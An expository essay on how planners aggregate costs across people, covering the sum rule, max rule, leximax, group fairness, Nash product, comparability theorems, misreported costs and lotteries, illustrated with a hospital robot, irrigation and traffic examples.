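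Horton objects to both perspectives. A rescuer with an immediate perspective would take the larger package if they could choose the whole package on Monday, but would refuse to reach it one day at a time. A rescuer with a planning perspective would save the two lives on Monday if they expected to survive the week, but the 40 arms if they expected to die that night. Wu replies that each objection relies on the other perspective, so defenders of relevance only have to choose one perspective.

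A planner who uses relevance must decide in advance whether to judge the robot's crossings one by one or as a package. A planner who uses any separable ranking, such as the sum rule, a power sum or leximax, doesn't have to make that choice when each decision affects different people and leaves later options unchanged. If each day's choice is better under the ranking, the whole sequence is better too. Mann (2026) develops the relevance view further and defends it against objections.

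## Does each cost belong to a person?

The entries in the cost vector also depend on whether the robot's crossings are judged one by one or together. Suppose the robot crosses the building on five days. Under schedule X, person 1 waits four minutes every day and nobody else waits. Under schedule Y, each day a different person waits six minutes. If each entry is one person's delay on one day, the largest entry is 4 under X and 6 under Y, so the max rule picks X. If each entry is one person's total delay over all five days, the largest entry is 20 under X and 6 under Y, so the max rule picks Y.

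The case for the max rule rests on complaints people can make on their own behalf. Person 1's complaint against schedule X is that she loses 20 minutes while nobody else loses any. The max rule reflects that complaint only if a single entry contains her whole cost and nobody else's. The sum rule depends much less on how costs are grouped into entries. The delays total 20 minutes under X and 30 under Y, whether the planner adds them up by day or by person.

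### Other things to take a maximum over

Planners often minimise a maximum whose entries are not people's costs. The formula stays the same, but its purpose changes:

| Each entry is | Minimising the largest entry |
|---|---|
| One person's whole cost | protects the person who bears the most |
| The total cost at one time step | lowers the peak |
| The total cost in one scenario | makes the plan robust to the worst case |
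| The penalty for breaking one rule | limits the most serious breach |
| The average cost in one group | limits how badly any group does on average |

Only the first row describes the rule that Rawls and Scanlon inspired. A planner who wants to keep the worst day's total delay low also picks schedule X, because that total is 4 minutes rather than 6, but under X person 1 waits every day.

Robust planning can also harm individuals. Suppose the lift might break down. Under one plan, person 1 loses twelve minutes whether or not it does, and the others lose none. Under a second plan, all five people lose three minutes if the lift breaks down and one minute if it works. The worst-case totals are 12 and 15 minutes, so a planner who minimises the worst-case total chooses the first plan, although nobody would lose more than three minutes under the second.

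When penalties are attached to rules, one person may suffer from several breaches. Suppose a robot can either block person 1's doorway and hold up her lift, with a penalty of 5 for each, or block person 2's path, with a penalty of 6. If the penalties measure harm accurately, the first option does 10 units of harm to person 1 and the second does 6 to person 2. A planner that minimizes the largest single penalty still chooses the first option, because 5 is less than 6. Some planners for automated driving combine several of these maxima in one formula, which makes it even harder to tell whom the formula protects.

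### Averages and maxima across groups

A planner may care about groups because their members share interests, or because one group has done badly in the past. Suppose persons 1 to 4 are visitors and person 5 is a nurse, and the planner wants neither group to lose much time on average. The robot's four plans then compare as follows, in minutes:

| Plan | Visitors' average | Nurse's delay | Worse average | Average of the two groups' longest delays |
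|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A planner who minimises the worse average chooses plan A, because person 1's ten minutes average only 2.5 minutes per visitor. Although the planner is minimising a maximum, person 1 gets the longest delay that any of the four plans imposes on anyone.

The choice also depends on how the planner divides people into groups. If person 1 formed one group and the other four people formed the second, plan A would score 10 and come last, while B and C would tie for first at 3. A rule of this kind violates anonymity between individuals, since moving the ten minutes from person 1 to the nurse raises the score from 2.5 to 10. It also violates the transfer principle. If one visitor waits four minutes, the nurse waits two and the other visitors don't wait, moving a minute from that visitor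 to the nurse leaves both waiting three minutes but raises the score from 2 to 3.

The last two columns of the table come from the study of elections by district. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2021), in *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice*, consider votes in which each district picks a representative option and a second stage picks the winner using only those representatives. They propose two objectives for such votes and describe both as measures of fairness between districts:

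- The maximum of averages takes the average cost in each district and then the largest of these averages.
- The average of maxima takes the largest individual cost in each district and then averages these across districts.

If every district contains one person, the maximum of averages is the max rule, and the average of maxima ranks options as the sum rule does. If everyone lives in one district, these roles are reversed. Between these extremes, neither objective reliably protects the person who bears the most. The average of maxima happens to select plan C here, but it also ranks a plan whose longest delays are ten minutes in one group and zero in the other above a plan whose longest delay is six minutes in both.

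This example, adapted from *Metric Distortion under Group-Fair Objectives* (Amanatidis, Anshelevich and colleagues, 2024), separates fairness between groups from fairness to individuals. Ten people live on a street at position 0, 90 at position 2 and 10 at position 4. A planner can put a clinic at position 1 or position 3, and each person's cost is their distance to it. Either site gives a total distance of 130 and a longest distance of 3, so the sites tie under both the sum rule and the max rule.

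Now suppose that the ten people at position 4 form one group, and that each of ten other groups has one member at position 0 and nine at position 2. The worst group average is 3 with the clinic at position 1 and 1.2 with it at position 3, so a planner who minimises the worst group average would choose position 3. But the ten people at position 0 must then travel as far as the ten at position 4 would have travelled to position 1. The planner has spread the ten longest journeys over ten groups without shortening them. This is an improvement only if it is bad in itself for a burden to fall mostly on one group.

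Amanatidis and colleagues also prove that if a planner ignores the groups and minimises the total distance, the worst group average is at most three times the smallest possible. For the proof, let *w* be the site with the smallest total distance, *o* the site with the smallest worst group average, and *m* the worst group average at *o*.

1. At least one group is no farther from *w*, in total, than from *o*. Otherwise *o* would have the smaller total.
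2. Members of that group are on average at most *m* from *o*, and so at most *m* from *w*. The two sites are therefore at most 2*m* apart.
3. Replacing *o* with *w* adds at most 2*m* to anyone's journey, so no group's average exceeds 3*m*.

The guarantee depends on costs behaving like distances, which delays don't always do. If one plan delays the only person in one group by 99 minutes, and another delays each of the hundred people in a second group by one minute, the sum rule picks the first plan because its total delay is 99 minutes rather than 100. But the worst group average is 99 minutes under the first plan and one minute under the second.

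Voting by district loses more information, because people report only how they rank the options and the second stage uses only the districts' representatives. Abam, Kareshki and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting*, work out how much worse the winner can be than the best option. Without lotteries, the best voting procedure can give a stronger guarantee to the worst-off individual than to the worst-off district. It can keep the largest individual cost within 3 times the minimum, but the highest district average only within 5 times. For the average of the districts' largest individual costs, the best guarantee is between about 4.2 and 7 times the minimum. If both stages may use lotteries, a factor of 3 is achievable for all three measures.

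### Ranking plans by the rules they keep

Planners also rank plans by which rules they break, without adding up penalties or taking the largest. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022), a plan either satisfies a value or violates it. A value can concern the whole plan, such as never doing anything dangerous. The planner sorts the values into priority levels and compares two plans at the top level first, moving down a level only if they tie.

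A planner can compare two plans within a level by set inclusion or by count. Under set inclusion, one plan is better if it satisfies every value the other satisfies and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other violates, neither is better, and lower levels cannot decide between them. Under counting, the plan that satisfies more values at that level is better, so the planner can always rank the two.

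Grandi and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which delays the delivery, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot's values are avoiding danger, which has the highest priority, and avoiding annoyance, which comes next. It also has the goals of reaching its destination and avoiding delay. If these goals rank below both values, the robot asks the person to move. If the delivery is urgent, its operators can rank the goals above avoiding annoyance, and the robot sounds the horn. Even then, it asks when it is near the operating theatre, because avoiding danger still ranks first.

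Asking may make a patient wait for blood, while sounding the horn disturbs people in the corridor. The order of the levels determines who bears the cost, and the planner never compares how much each person loses. Once the robot has broken the rule against annoying people, the ranking gives it no reason to annoy one person rather than fifty.

Leximax is also lexicographic, but it sorts each plan's costs by size, so whoever bears the largest cost comes first. A fixed order of rules always favours the people its highest rules protect. If each level contained one person's interests instead of a rule, the person at the top would be a dictator.

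Giving each person a separate value at the same level avoids this, but it doesn't protect the worst-off. Suppose a plan satisfies a person's value only if that person doesn't wait. Of the five people's values, plan A satisfies those of persons 2 to 5, plan D satisfies those of persons 3 and 4, plan C satisfies only person 5's, and plan B satisfies none. Plan A therefore ranks first by both count and inclusion, although person 1 waits ten minutes. Counting also ranks D above C, but inclusion doesn't rank either above the other.

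But these values treat a one-minute delay and a ten-minute delay alike. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to varying degrees. A planner can work around this when delays come in whole minutes. For each person, the top level would contain the value that they wait less than ten minutes, the next level the value that they wait less than nine, and so on down to less than one. Comparing plans by count then gives exactly the leximax order. This takes fifty values, each referring to one person's whole delay.

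Researchers who train agents by reward have another way to handle degrees, called thresholded lexicographic ordering. The agent first compares its options on a safety score, treating all scores above a threshold as equal to the threshold, and then breaks ties by task performance. With a threshold of −2, options with safety scores of −1 and 0 tie, so the agent picks the one that performs the task better. An option with a safety score of −3 loses to both, however well it performs the task.

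### The soft maximin experiments

A threshold makes an agent ignore its task whenever safety falls short, and ignore further gains in safety once it has reached the threshold. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, looked for a smoother compromise between adding scores and attending only to the lowest. Their most successful rule, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), transforms each score x and then adds the results:

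f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x is zero or below

Losses therefore weigh much more than gains. An agent needs a score of about 4.6 on one objective to make up for −1 on another, about 594 to make up for −2, and more than 190 million to make up for −3. If each score belonged to one person, SFELLA would be a prioritarian rule with the same properties as the power sums.

Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA in four gridworlds, small simulated mazes made of squares. In one of them, an agent has to carry bottles from one end of a row to the other and may drop and break some on the way. The agent receives one score for the task and another, called the alignment score, for its side effects. The researchers mainly compared SFELLA with a plain sum of the two scores and with a thresholded rule that put alignment first. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated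 every experiment 100 times.

In the breakable-bottles world, SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded rule. An agent using the thresholded rule sometimes stalled while holding two bottles, because every move that could finish the task risked breaking a bottle. The two rules did equally well by the end of training, but SFELLA made fewer mistakes while learning. In another world, where the agent had to push a box out of its way, the thresholded rule did better.

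The team also multiplied one score at a time by factors from 0.01 to 100. They expected this to affect the thresholded rule most, since its threshold suited the original scale. When they rescaled the alignment score, SFELLA did better in 5 of the 16 settings and worse in 2, so support for their expectation is mixed at best. SFELLA also depends on scale. If a change of units turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 100, the exponential makes the penalty enormous.

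Further experiments gave agents food and drink to balance. An agent that added the two scores settled on one resource to avoid the cost of moving between them, while SFELLA agents collected both. This is a good reason not to add food and drink scores, since a single agent needs both resources and drinking more does not relieve its hunger. But it isn't evidence that adding across people is unfair. A defender of the sum rule can agree, work out how badly off each person is given their food and drink, and then add across people.

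Smith and colleagues pointed out that each objective could instead represent a different person's preferences, in which case balancing the objectives would be a form of fairness between people. They didn't test this. In the gridworlds used to compare SFELLA with the thresholded rule, the scores measured how well one agent did its task and how little it disturbed its surroundings.

Later work by Pihlakas, one of the three researchers, has mostly shown how hard it is to get agents to balance objectives at all. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that safety objectives should act as soft constraints, which an agent may trade off slightly but whose weight grows exponentially with the violation. He built a set of gridworlds to test this, including one where an agent must keep both its food and its drink within a healthy range. When the layout of that gridworld varied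 between episodes, agents that moved at random scored about −182, and three standard learning algorithms did no better after about a million training steps. Simple hand-written rules scored 16.

One of these gridworlds does have two agents, which share a single food tile. Each earns a cooperation point whenever it lets the other eat. Again with varying layouts, the trained agents scored −82 or lower, hand-written rules scored 41.5, and the language model GPT-4o-mini scored 11 in its only trial. But Pihlakas reports the average over both agents, so these figures don't show whether one of them went hungry.

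In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small language models from 2024 to divide ten units between two objectives at each of 100 steps. Both objectives had diminishing returns, and the models saw a separate penalty for imbalance. The models often divided the units sensibly at first and then put everything into one objective. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first objective from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to balance the objectives helped but did not prevent the failures.

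Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that developers may have caused this by adding up rewards during training, and they propose rewards with diminishing returns as a remedy. They have not tested the remedy, and they offer other explanations, such as the models copying their own recent answers. If copying is the cause, changing how the rewards combine may not help.

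## What each rule must be able to compare between people

Even when each entry in a cost vector is one person's whole cost, a planner may not know how to compare one person's number with another's. Delays can all be measured in minutes, but the harm they cause may not share a scale. For example, a ten-minute delay may make person 1 miss a train, while a three-minute delay may hardly bother person 2.

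To add costs, a planner has to know how one person's gain compares in size with another's loss, but to find the largest cost, she only has to know who is worst off. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, use this difference to help engineers choose a rule, drawing on theorems by Sen, by d'Aspremont and Gevers, and by the economist Kevin Roberts.

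### Four levels of comparability

A day at 20 degrees Celsius is warmer than a day at 10 degrees, but not twice as warm, because the ratio changes when we convert to Fahrenheit. Similarly, economists specify which rescalings of people's costs should make no difference, and count a comparison between people as meaningful only if it holds under all of them.

| What the planner can compare | Permitted rescaling of cᵢ | A meaningful statement |
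|---|---|---|
| Levels only | φ(cᵢ), with the same φ for everyone | Person 1 is worse off than person 2 |
| Differences only | a·cᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a for everyone | Person 1 loses twice as much as person 2 gains |
| Both | a·cᵢ + b, with the same a and b for everyone | Either of the above |
| Neither | aᵢ·cᵢ + bᵢ, with separate numbers for each person | Moving from plan C to A costs person 1 3.5 times as much as moving from C to D |

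Here a and every aᵢ are positive, and φ is any function that gives a larger number for a larger cost. The planner's ranking must stay the same under every permitted rescaling, so the more rescalings a level permits, the less information she can use.

### Rescaling the robot's delays

Suppose person 5 has already lost 20 minutes today, and the planner adds this to her delay under every plan. Alternatively, suppose the planner squares everyone's delay. The scores change as follows:

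| Plan | Total | Total with 20 added | Total of squares | Largest | Largest with 20 added | Largest square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 15 | 35 | 45 | 3 | 23 | 9 |
| C | 12 | 32 | 36 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| D | 11 | 31 | 43 | 5 | 23 | 25 |

Adding 20 minutes to person 5's delay raises every total equally, so the sum rule still ranks the plans A, D, C, B. But person 5 is now the worst-off under every plan, so the max rule ranks the plans by her delay alone. A and C, which do not delay her further, tie for first at 20 minutes, and B and D tie at 23.

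Squaring the losses has the opposite effect. The max rule's ranking stays the same because squaring doesn't change who is worse off than whom. Under the sum rule, plan A falls from first to last because the relative sizes of people's losses change.

Rescaling one person's costs alone can change how either rule ranks the plans. Doubling person 1's delays puts plan A last under the sum rule, with a total of 20 compared with 15 for C. Dividing them by ten instead puts plan A first under the max rule, with a largest cost of 1 compared with 3 for every other plan.

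### Which rules each level allows

The theorem applies to a planner who must be able to rank at least three plans, whatever they cost each person. It assumes three conditions:

- Weak Pareto: if everyone's cost is lower under one plan, that plan ranks higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two plans depends only on people's costs under those two plans.
- Continuity: a small enough change in costs cannot reverse a strict ranking.

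The planner may also require anonymity, which is inappropriate if some people have a prior right to more. The comparability level then narrows her choice:

| What the planner can compare | What she can use |
|---|---|
| Differences only | A weighted sum, or the plain sum if she requires anonymity |
| Levels only | With anonymity, the cost at one fixed rank, and the max rule if she adds an equity condition |
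| Both | The average cost plus a term that depends on how far each person is from the average |
| Neither | One person's cost alone, or a product of savings if she may use a benchmark |

A short proof, which d'Aspremont and Gevers credit to the mathematician John Milnor, shows why comparable differences lead to the sum. Suppose two plans have equal totals, (10, 0) and (4, 6). Anonymity lets us reorder the second as (6, 4). Since only differences matter, we can subtract the same amount from one person's cost in both plans without changing how the plans rank. Subtracting 6 from the first person's cost leaves (4, 0) and (0, 4), which tie by anonymity, so the original plans tie too. If the second plan is instead (4, 8), its total is 12. Lowering each person's cost by a minute turns it into (3, 7), which ties with (10, 0) by the same method. By weak Pareto, (4, 8) is worse than (3, 7), so it is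 also worse than (10, 0).

The argument from comparable differences does not need gambles, unlike Harsanyi's theorem. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the argument still works if the planner considers only costs already measured on comparable scales, rather than every possible list of numbers.

A planner who can compare only levels cannot give a large loss more weight than a small one. Suppose she must choose between delaying two people by (10, 0) minutes and by (9, 8) minutes. She knows only the order of these delays, which is 0, 8, 9, 10. Replacing 8 with 1 and 9 with 2 keeps that order, so she must rank (10, 0) against (9, 8) exactly as she ranks (10, 0) against (2, 1). Most people would choose (2, 1), which delays one person eight minutes less and the other one minute more. A planner who agrees must also choose (9, 8), which delays one person one minute less and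 the other eight minutes more. Hammond equity requires this kind of trade, and here it results from not knowing how much anyone gains or loses.

Comparing cost levels between people does not by itself favour the worst-off. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Welfarist Control Design* that such comparisons and anonymity together allow any rule that minimises the cost at one fixed rank, such as the largest, the median or even the smallest. The transfer principle then rules out every rank except the largest. For example, moving a minute of cost from the first person to the second in (10, 5, 0) gives (9, 6, 0), which reduces inequality between them but raises the median from 5 to 6. d'Aspremont and Gevers reach leximin, the benefit version of leximax, by using strong Pareto and separability in place of continuity. They too need an equity condition, because their other conditions also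 allow the reverse rule, which puts the best-off first.

If both levels and differences are comparable, the theorem allows a family of rules that includes the sum rule, the max rule, the total plus a multiple of the largest cost, and the generalised Gini rules. It excludes power sums with p above 1, because adding the same delay to everyone can change how these rules rank the options. A planner can use power sums only if zero has a fixed meaning, so that the only permitted rescaling is a common change of unit. Switching from minutes to seconds multiplies every score by 60ᵖ, which doesn't change the order.

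### The Nash product

When nothing is comparable between people, the only rules that satisfy the conditions follow one person's costs and ignore everyone else's. This is a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem. If the planner also requires anonymity, no rule qualifies. She can avoid this by relaxing independence, so that her ranking may also depend on a fixed benchmark that is worse for everyone than any available plan. She then subtracts each person's cost from their benchmark cost, multiplies the savings together, and chooses the plan with the largest product. This product is called the Nash product, after John Nash's work on bargaining.

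Suppose that without a plan the robot would delay everyone by 12 minutes. Plan A saves person 1 two minutes and the others 12 each, so the product of the savings is 2 × 12 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 41,472. The product is 59,049 for B, 78,732 for C and 81,648 for D, so D has the highest. Counting each of person 1's minutes as two doubles every plan's product, so the order stays the same. If person 5 lost 20 minutes earlier, those minutes add to her delay both with and without a plan, so they cancel out of her saving.

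The choice of benchmark can change which plan wins. With a benchmark of 60 minutes for everyone, plan A wins and the whole ranking matches the sum rule's, because each person's saving is so large that a minute is nearly the same fraction of it for everyone. With a 12-minute benchmark, person 1's last few minutes are a large part of what she can save. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts that Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, who proposed the Nash product as a measure of social welfare in 1979, used one of the worst states imaginable, such as everyone's death, as the benchmark. An engineer would more likely use the service people get when the system fails.

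The Nash product therefore still requires some comparison between people, though not of their units. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that a fixed zero already carries some comparable information. When the planner measures everyone from the benchmark, she treats it as the right starting point for each of them, even if it leaves some much worse off than others.

### What the theorem leaves to the planner

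The robot's delays are all in minutes, so if minutes are what matters, both levels and differences can be compared between people. The theorem then allows the sum rule, the max rule and many rules between them. The theorem can rule out the sum rule only if the planner thinks minutes are a poor guide to how much people lose.

Shilov and colleagues accept that limiting comparability can be a deliberate choice about fairness, as well as a response to poor data. A planner may know exactly how many minutes each person loses and still decide that only the order of the losses should count. The theorem shows what follows from that moral decision but does not justify it. d'Aspremont and Gevers considered the argument that leximin is easier to use because it needs only comparisons of levels. They thought this advantage was illusory once the planner could compare people at all, and they regarded comparing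 both levels and differences as the natural assumption.

The comparability level also limits what a planner may conclude from the scores. Plan A's total is a third lower than plan B's, 10 minutes against 15. After we add person 5's earlier delay, the totals are 30 and 35, and A's is only a seventh lower. If only differences are comparable, "a third lower" has no meaning, even though A still beats B. Shilov and colleagues prove that ratios between changes in the total remain meaningful. Switching from B to A saves five minutes and switching from B to C saves three, so the first saving is five-thirds of the second whether or not we include the earlier delay.

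### Sharing irrigation water

Shilov and colleagues apply the theorem to farmers who draw on a limited supply of water. More water helps every farmer, but the benefit depends on crops, soil and rain, and a regulator cannot easily compare it between farms. They therefore treat the farmers' costs as non-comparable and use the Nash product, with zero water as the benchmark. They drop anonymity because some farmers hold more water rights than others.

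Suppose farmer i holds rᵢ water shares and receives xᵢ units of water, each of which lowers the farmer's costs by qᵢ. The regulator maximises

(q₁x₁)^r₁ × … × (qₙxₙ)^rₙ.

The values of qᵢ multiply the product by the same number however the regulator divides the water, so they don't affect which division is best. A little more water for farmer i raises the product by a proportion rᵢ/xᵢ per unit. At the best division, rᵢ/xᵢ must be the same for every farmer, because otherwise the regulator could raise the product by moving water from a farmer with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio. Each farmer therefore receives water in proportion to rᵢ.

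If one farmer has three shares and another has one, dividing 80 units of water by shares gives them 60 and 20, even if the second farmer gains ten times as much from each unit. The sum rule would give the second farmer all the water. It would do so even if the regulator weighted the farmers' benefits by their shares, because the second farmer's weighted benefit per unit would still be larger (1 × 10 against 3 × 1).

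Many authorities already allocate water in proportion to shares, and the theorem gives them a reason to do so without investigating each farm. But the calculation assumes that each extra unit helps a farmer as much as the last. If the first farmer's benefit grew only with the square root of the water received, the Nash product would give 48 units to the first farmer and 32 to the second. The regulator can therefore ignore how much water is worth to each farmer, but not how quickly its value falls as the farmer receives more. The rule also takes the distribution of water rights as given, so the result is only as fair as that distribution.

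### Sending commuters down two roads

In Shilov and colleagues' traffic example, 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters share the last part of their journey, where a planner can send each of them by a fast road or a slow one. Suppose the slow road always takes 20 minutes, while the fast road takes a quarter of a minute for each car on it. Suppose the long-distance commuters have already driven for 15 minutes when they reach the shared part.

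Without a planner, all 80 would take the fast road and make it as slow as the other. The smallest total comes from sending 40 down each road, so that the fast road takes ten minutes. The comparability level then affects who gets to use it:

| What the planner can compare | Rule | Who takes the fast road | Long journey (minutes) | Short journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences only | Sum | Any 40 commuters | 25 or 35 | 10 or 20 |
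| Both | Sum plus a multiple of the maximum | All the long-distance commuters | 25 | 20 |
| Neither | Nash product, with no planner as the benchmark | Everyone, half the time | 30 on average | 15 on average |

Shilov and colleagues give a reason for each choice. Differences are comparable if tolls put a common money value on time and the planner ignores differences in income. Both levels and differences are comparable if the planner cares about travel time itself, since everyone has 24 hours in a day. The delays may not be comparable at all if long-distance commuters accepted a longer drive in return for a larger house.

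The planner has to decide whether to count the first 15 minutes. Under the sum rule, they add the same amount to every total. Under the Nash product, they cancel because long-distance commuters drive them with or without a planner. Only the rule that includes the maximum compensates people for them. There is less reason to compensate commuters who chose a distant house for its size than those who could not afford to live closer.

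The same issue arises when a planner decides whether to give priority to vehicles that have already been delayed. She still faces it if she uses the Nash product, because she has to choose a benchmark. If she measured everyone's savings against a 40-minute journey, instead of against the journey each commuter would have without her, maximizing the Nash product would also put all the long-distance commuters on the fast road.

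### Misreported and misestimated costs

People who know how a planner uses their reports may exaggerate. Under the sum rule, person 5 gains nothing by inventing 20 minutes of earlier delay, because the claim raises every plan's total equally. To change the result, she would have to exaggerate how much the choice of plan matters to her. Person 1 has more to gain from that kind of exaggeration. If she overstates her delays by more than a fifth, the robot switches from plan A to plan D, and her real delay falls from ten minutes to five. If she overstates them by more than half, it switches to plan C, and her real delay falls to three minutes.

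Under the max rule, person 5's invented 20 minutes are enough to make the robot choose a plan that does not delay her, and nobody else's delay matters until it exceeds 20 minutes. Suppose another plan makes persons 1 to 4 wait 20 minutes each and person 5 not wait at all. The max rule would rank it equal with A and C and above B, under which everyone really waits only three minutes.

A large enough exaggeration can distort the sum rule too, but it has to outweigh other people's costs. If person 5 multiplied her delays by 20, plan B would total 72, still better than the 80 for the plan that makes the other four wait 20 minutes each. To distort the max rule, she only has to appear worse off than everyone else.

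Under the Nash product, people cannot gain by exaggerating their units, but they can gain by lying about the benchmark. With a 12-minute benchmark, the robot chooses plan D and person 1 waits five minutes. If she claims that her delay without a plan would be only 10.5 minutes, her savings look smaller, so each minute changes them by a larger proportion. Plan C then scores 65,610 and plan D scores 64,152, so the robot chooses plan C and she waits three minutes. The planner can prevent this by setting the benchmark herself.

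Honest errors also affect the rules differently. Suppose a hundred people will each wait about five minutes, and the planner's estimates are wrong by up to two minutes either way. She has probably overestimated the delay of the person with the largest estimate, yet under the max rule she would help that person first. Under the sum rule she adds the estimates, so many of the errors cancel. But an error that affects everyone in the same way can be worse for the sum rule. If the harm from a delay grows with its square, a planner who measures harm in minutes will still apply the max rule correctly but may choose the wrong plan under the sum rule.

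Hall and colleagues generalise this point to any measurement that stands in for people's true costs. The measurement gives the right ranking if it differs from the true costs only by a rescaling that the comparability level permits. They recommend measurements that people cannot misreport, and give the example of households that sell solar power. When the grid is overloaded, its operator has to limit the households' output but does not know how much each one loses as a result. If the benchmark is that nobody exports power, the operator can use the Nash product and measure only exports, provided that each household's benefit rises linearly with its exports.

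Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, also treat households' benefits as non-comparable, but they reject the Nash product for this purpose because it can reduce a household's allowance after a grid expansion meant to help that household, which discourages investment. They prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which divides each household's gain over a fallback by the most it could gain if it did not have to share the grid. The operator then makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible.

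This applies the max rule's idea to fractions instead of raw costs. It needs a second reference point for each household, which can also be misleading. If the fallback is no generation and the operator gives every household the same fraction of its potential output, a household that overstates its potential will receive a larger allowance.

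## Planning under chance and over time

Even a planner who can compare everyone's costs may not know which costs a plan will impose. Suppose one of two people must bear a cost of 10 and a coin toss decides which. Each person's expected cost is 5, so the largest expected cost is 5. But somebody bears 10 whichever way the coin lands, so the expected largest cost is 10.

The max rule can therefore mean two things. Applied ex ante, before chance resolves, it minimises the largest expected cost. Applied ex post, to the costs that actually fall, it minimises the expected largest cost. The two versions rank these options differently:

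| Option | Expected total | Largest expected cost | Expected largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 bears 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A coin toss decides who bears 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Both bear 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A coin toss decides whether both bear 10 or neither does | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The sum rule ranks all four options equally and doesn't need the distinction. Expected costs add up to the expected total, so a planner who cares about totals gets the same answer before and after chance resolves, as Igarashi and Oh (2026) point out in *Fair Division of Lotteries*.

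Under the max rule, the ex ante figure is never higher than the ex post one. In every outcome, the largest cost is at least as big as any given person's cost, so its average is at least as big as that person's average. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study this gap for a planner who chooses a site for a facility after people report where they live. If two people live two miles apart and the planner picks one of their homes at random, each expects to travel one mile, the same as if the facility stood halfway between them. The ex ante max rule ranks these choices equally, although the random one always makes somebody travel two miles.

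Barak and Talgam-Cohen propose the ex ante measure partly because people also consider expected costs when they decide whether to report honestly. On a straight street, the planner can pick the leftmost or the rightmost reported home with equal probability. This makes the largest expected distance as small as possible, and nobody can gain by lying, because a false report can only move a possible site farther from the person lying. Judged ex post, the best method under which nobody can gain by lying guarantees only that the largest distance is at most 1.5 times the smallest possible. The ex ante measure is easier to satisfy partly because it doesn't count the long journey that somebody ends up making.

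### Diamond's objection

The sum rule ranks the coin toss and giving person 1 the whole cost equally. Diamond (1967) objected to this kind of indifference in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) retells his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B, and can either give the good to A or toss a coin for it. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the overall ranking follows expected utility theory, so if it is equally good for A or B to have the good, tossing a coin is no better than giving it to A. Many people think the toss is better because it gives B a chance.

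Judge Baldwin expressed the same intuition at the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. Baldwin said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, which he considered the fairest method and the only one that could guard against "partiality and oppression". A follower of the sum rule can accept that last reason, since a lottery may stop a biased official from favouring friends, but Diamond's objection applies even when the planner is impartial.

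It also applies to the max rule if the planner uses it ex post, since the expected largest cost is 10 with or without the toss. To favour the toss, a planner has to care about how expected costs are spread. One way is to minimise the sum of the squares of each person's expected cost, which is 100 if person 1 bears the cost for certain and 50 if a coin decides. But this planner ranks the toss above both of the outcomes it can lead to, which is hard to justify if only outcomes matter.

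Harsanyi replied in 1975 that when we act for other people we should follow, "if anything, higher standards of rationality" than in our own affairs. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) reports Sen's answer that higher standards need not include the disputed axiom. The paper adds that Harsanyi's premises prevent a planner from being more cautious about risk than the people she acts for.

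Harsanyi also argued that official lotteries would be unnecessary even if chance did make things fairer. Accidents of birth and life history already distribute advantages at random, and he saw no reason to think a bureaucrat's lottery fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If randomising were valuable in itself, we might have to use genetic engineering to reshuffle people's genes, and few people would consider that an improvement.

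Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but draw a different conclusion. In their view, nature's draw may already have given everyone a chance, so another draw need not add anything. They answer a puzzle about repeated tosses in the same way. If the coin gives the good to A, the government again has to choose between A and B, so it might seem that it should toss again, and so on forever. They reply that it need not toss again, because B has already had her chance.

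Their version of Harsanyi's theorem keeps expected utility for individuals but not for society. When two options are equally good for society but people disagree about which is preferable, they require a lottery between the two to be better than either one. They also require a lottery that gives the first option a one-third chance to be as good as one that gives it a two-thirds chance. Together with a Pareto condition and continuity, these requirements lead to a formula built from the squares and products of people's expected utilities.

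One example shows what a planner has to remember if she maximises the product of two people's expected utilities. She has one unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 to them and their second is worth 1. Her best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7 and the product is 49.

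Suppose person 1 wins the health. If the planner now recalculates the product of the two people's utilities, keeping to the plan gives 12 × 2 = 24, while giving all the money to person 2 gives 10 × 3 = 30, so she breaks the plan. To stay consistent, she has to average each person's utility with what they would have had if the coin had landed the other way, before multiplying. Keeping to the plan then gives 7 × 7 = 49, and breaking it gives 6 × 7.5 = 45.

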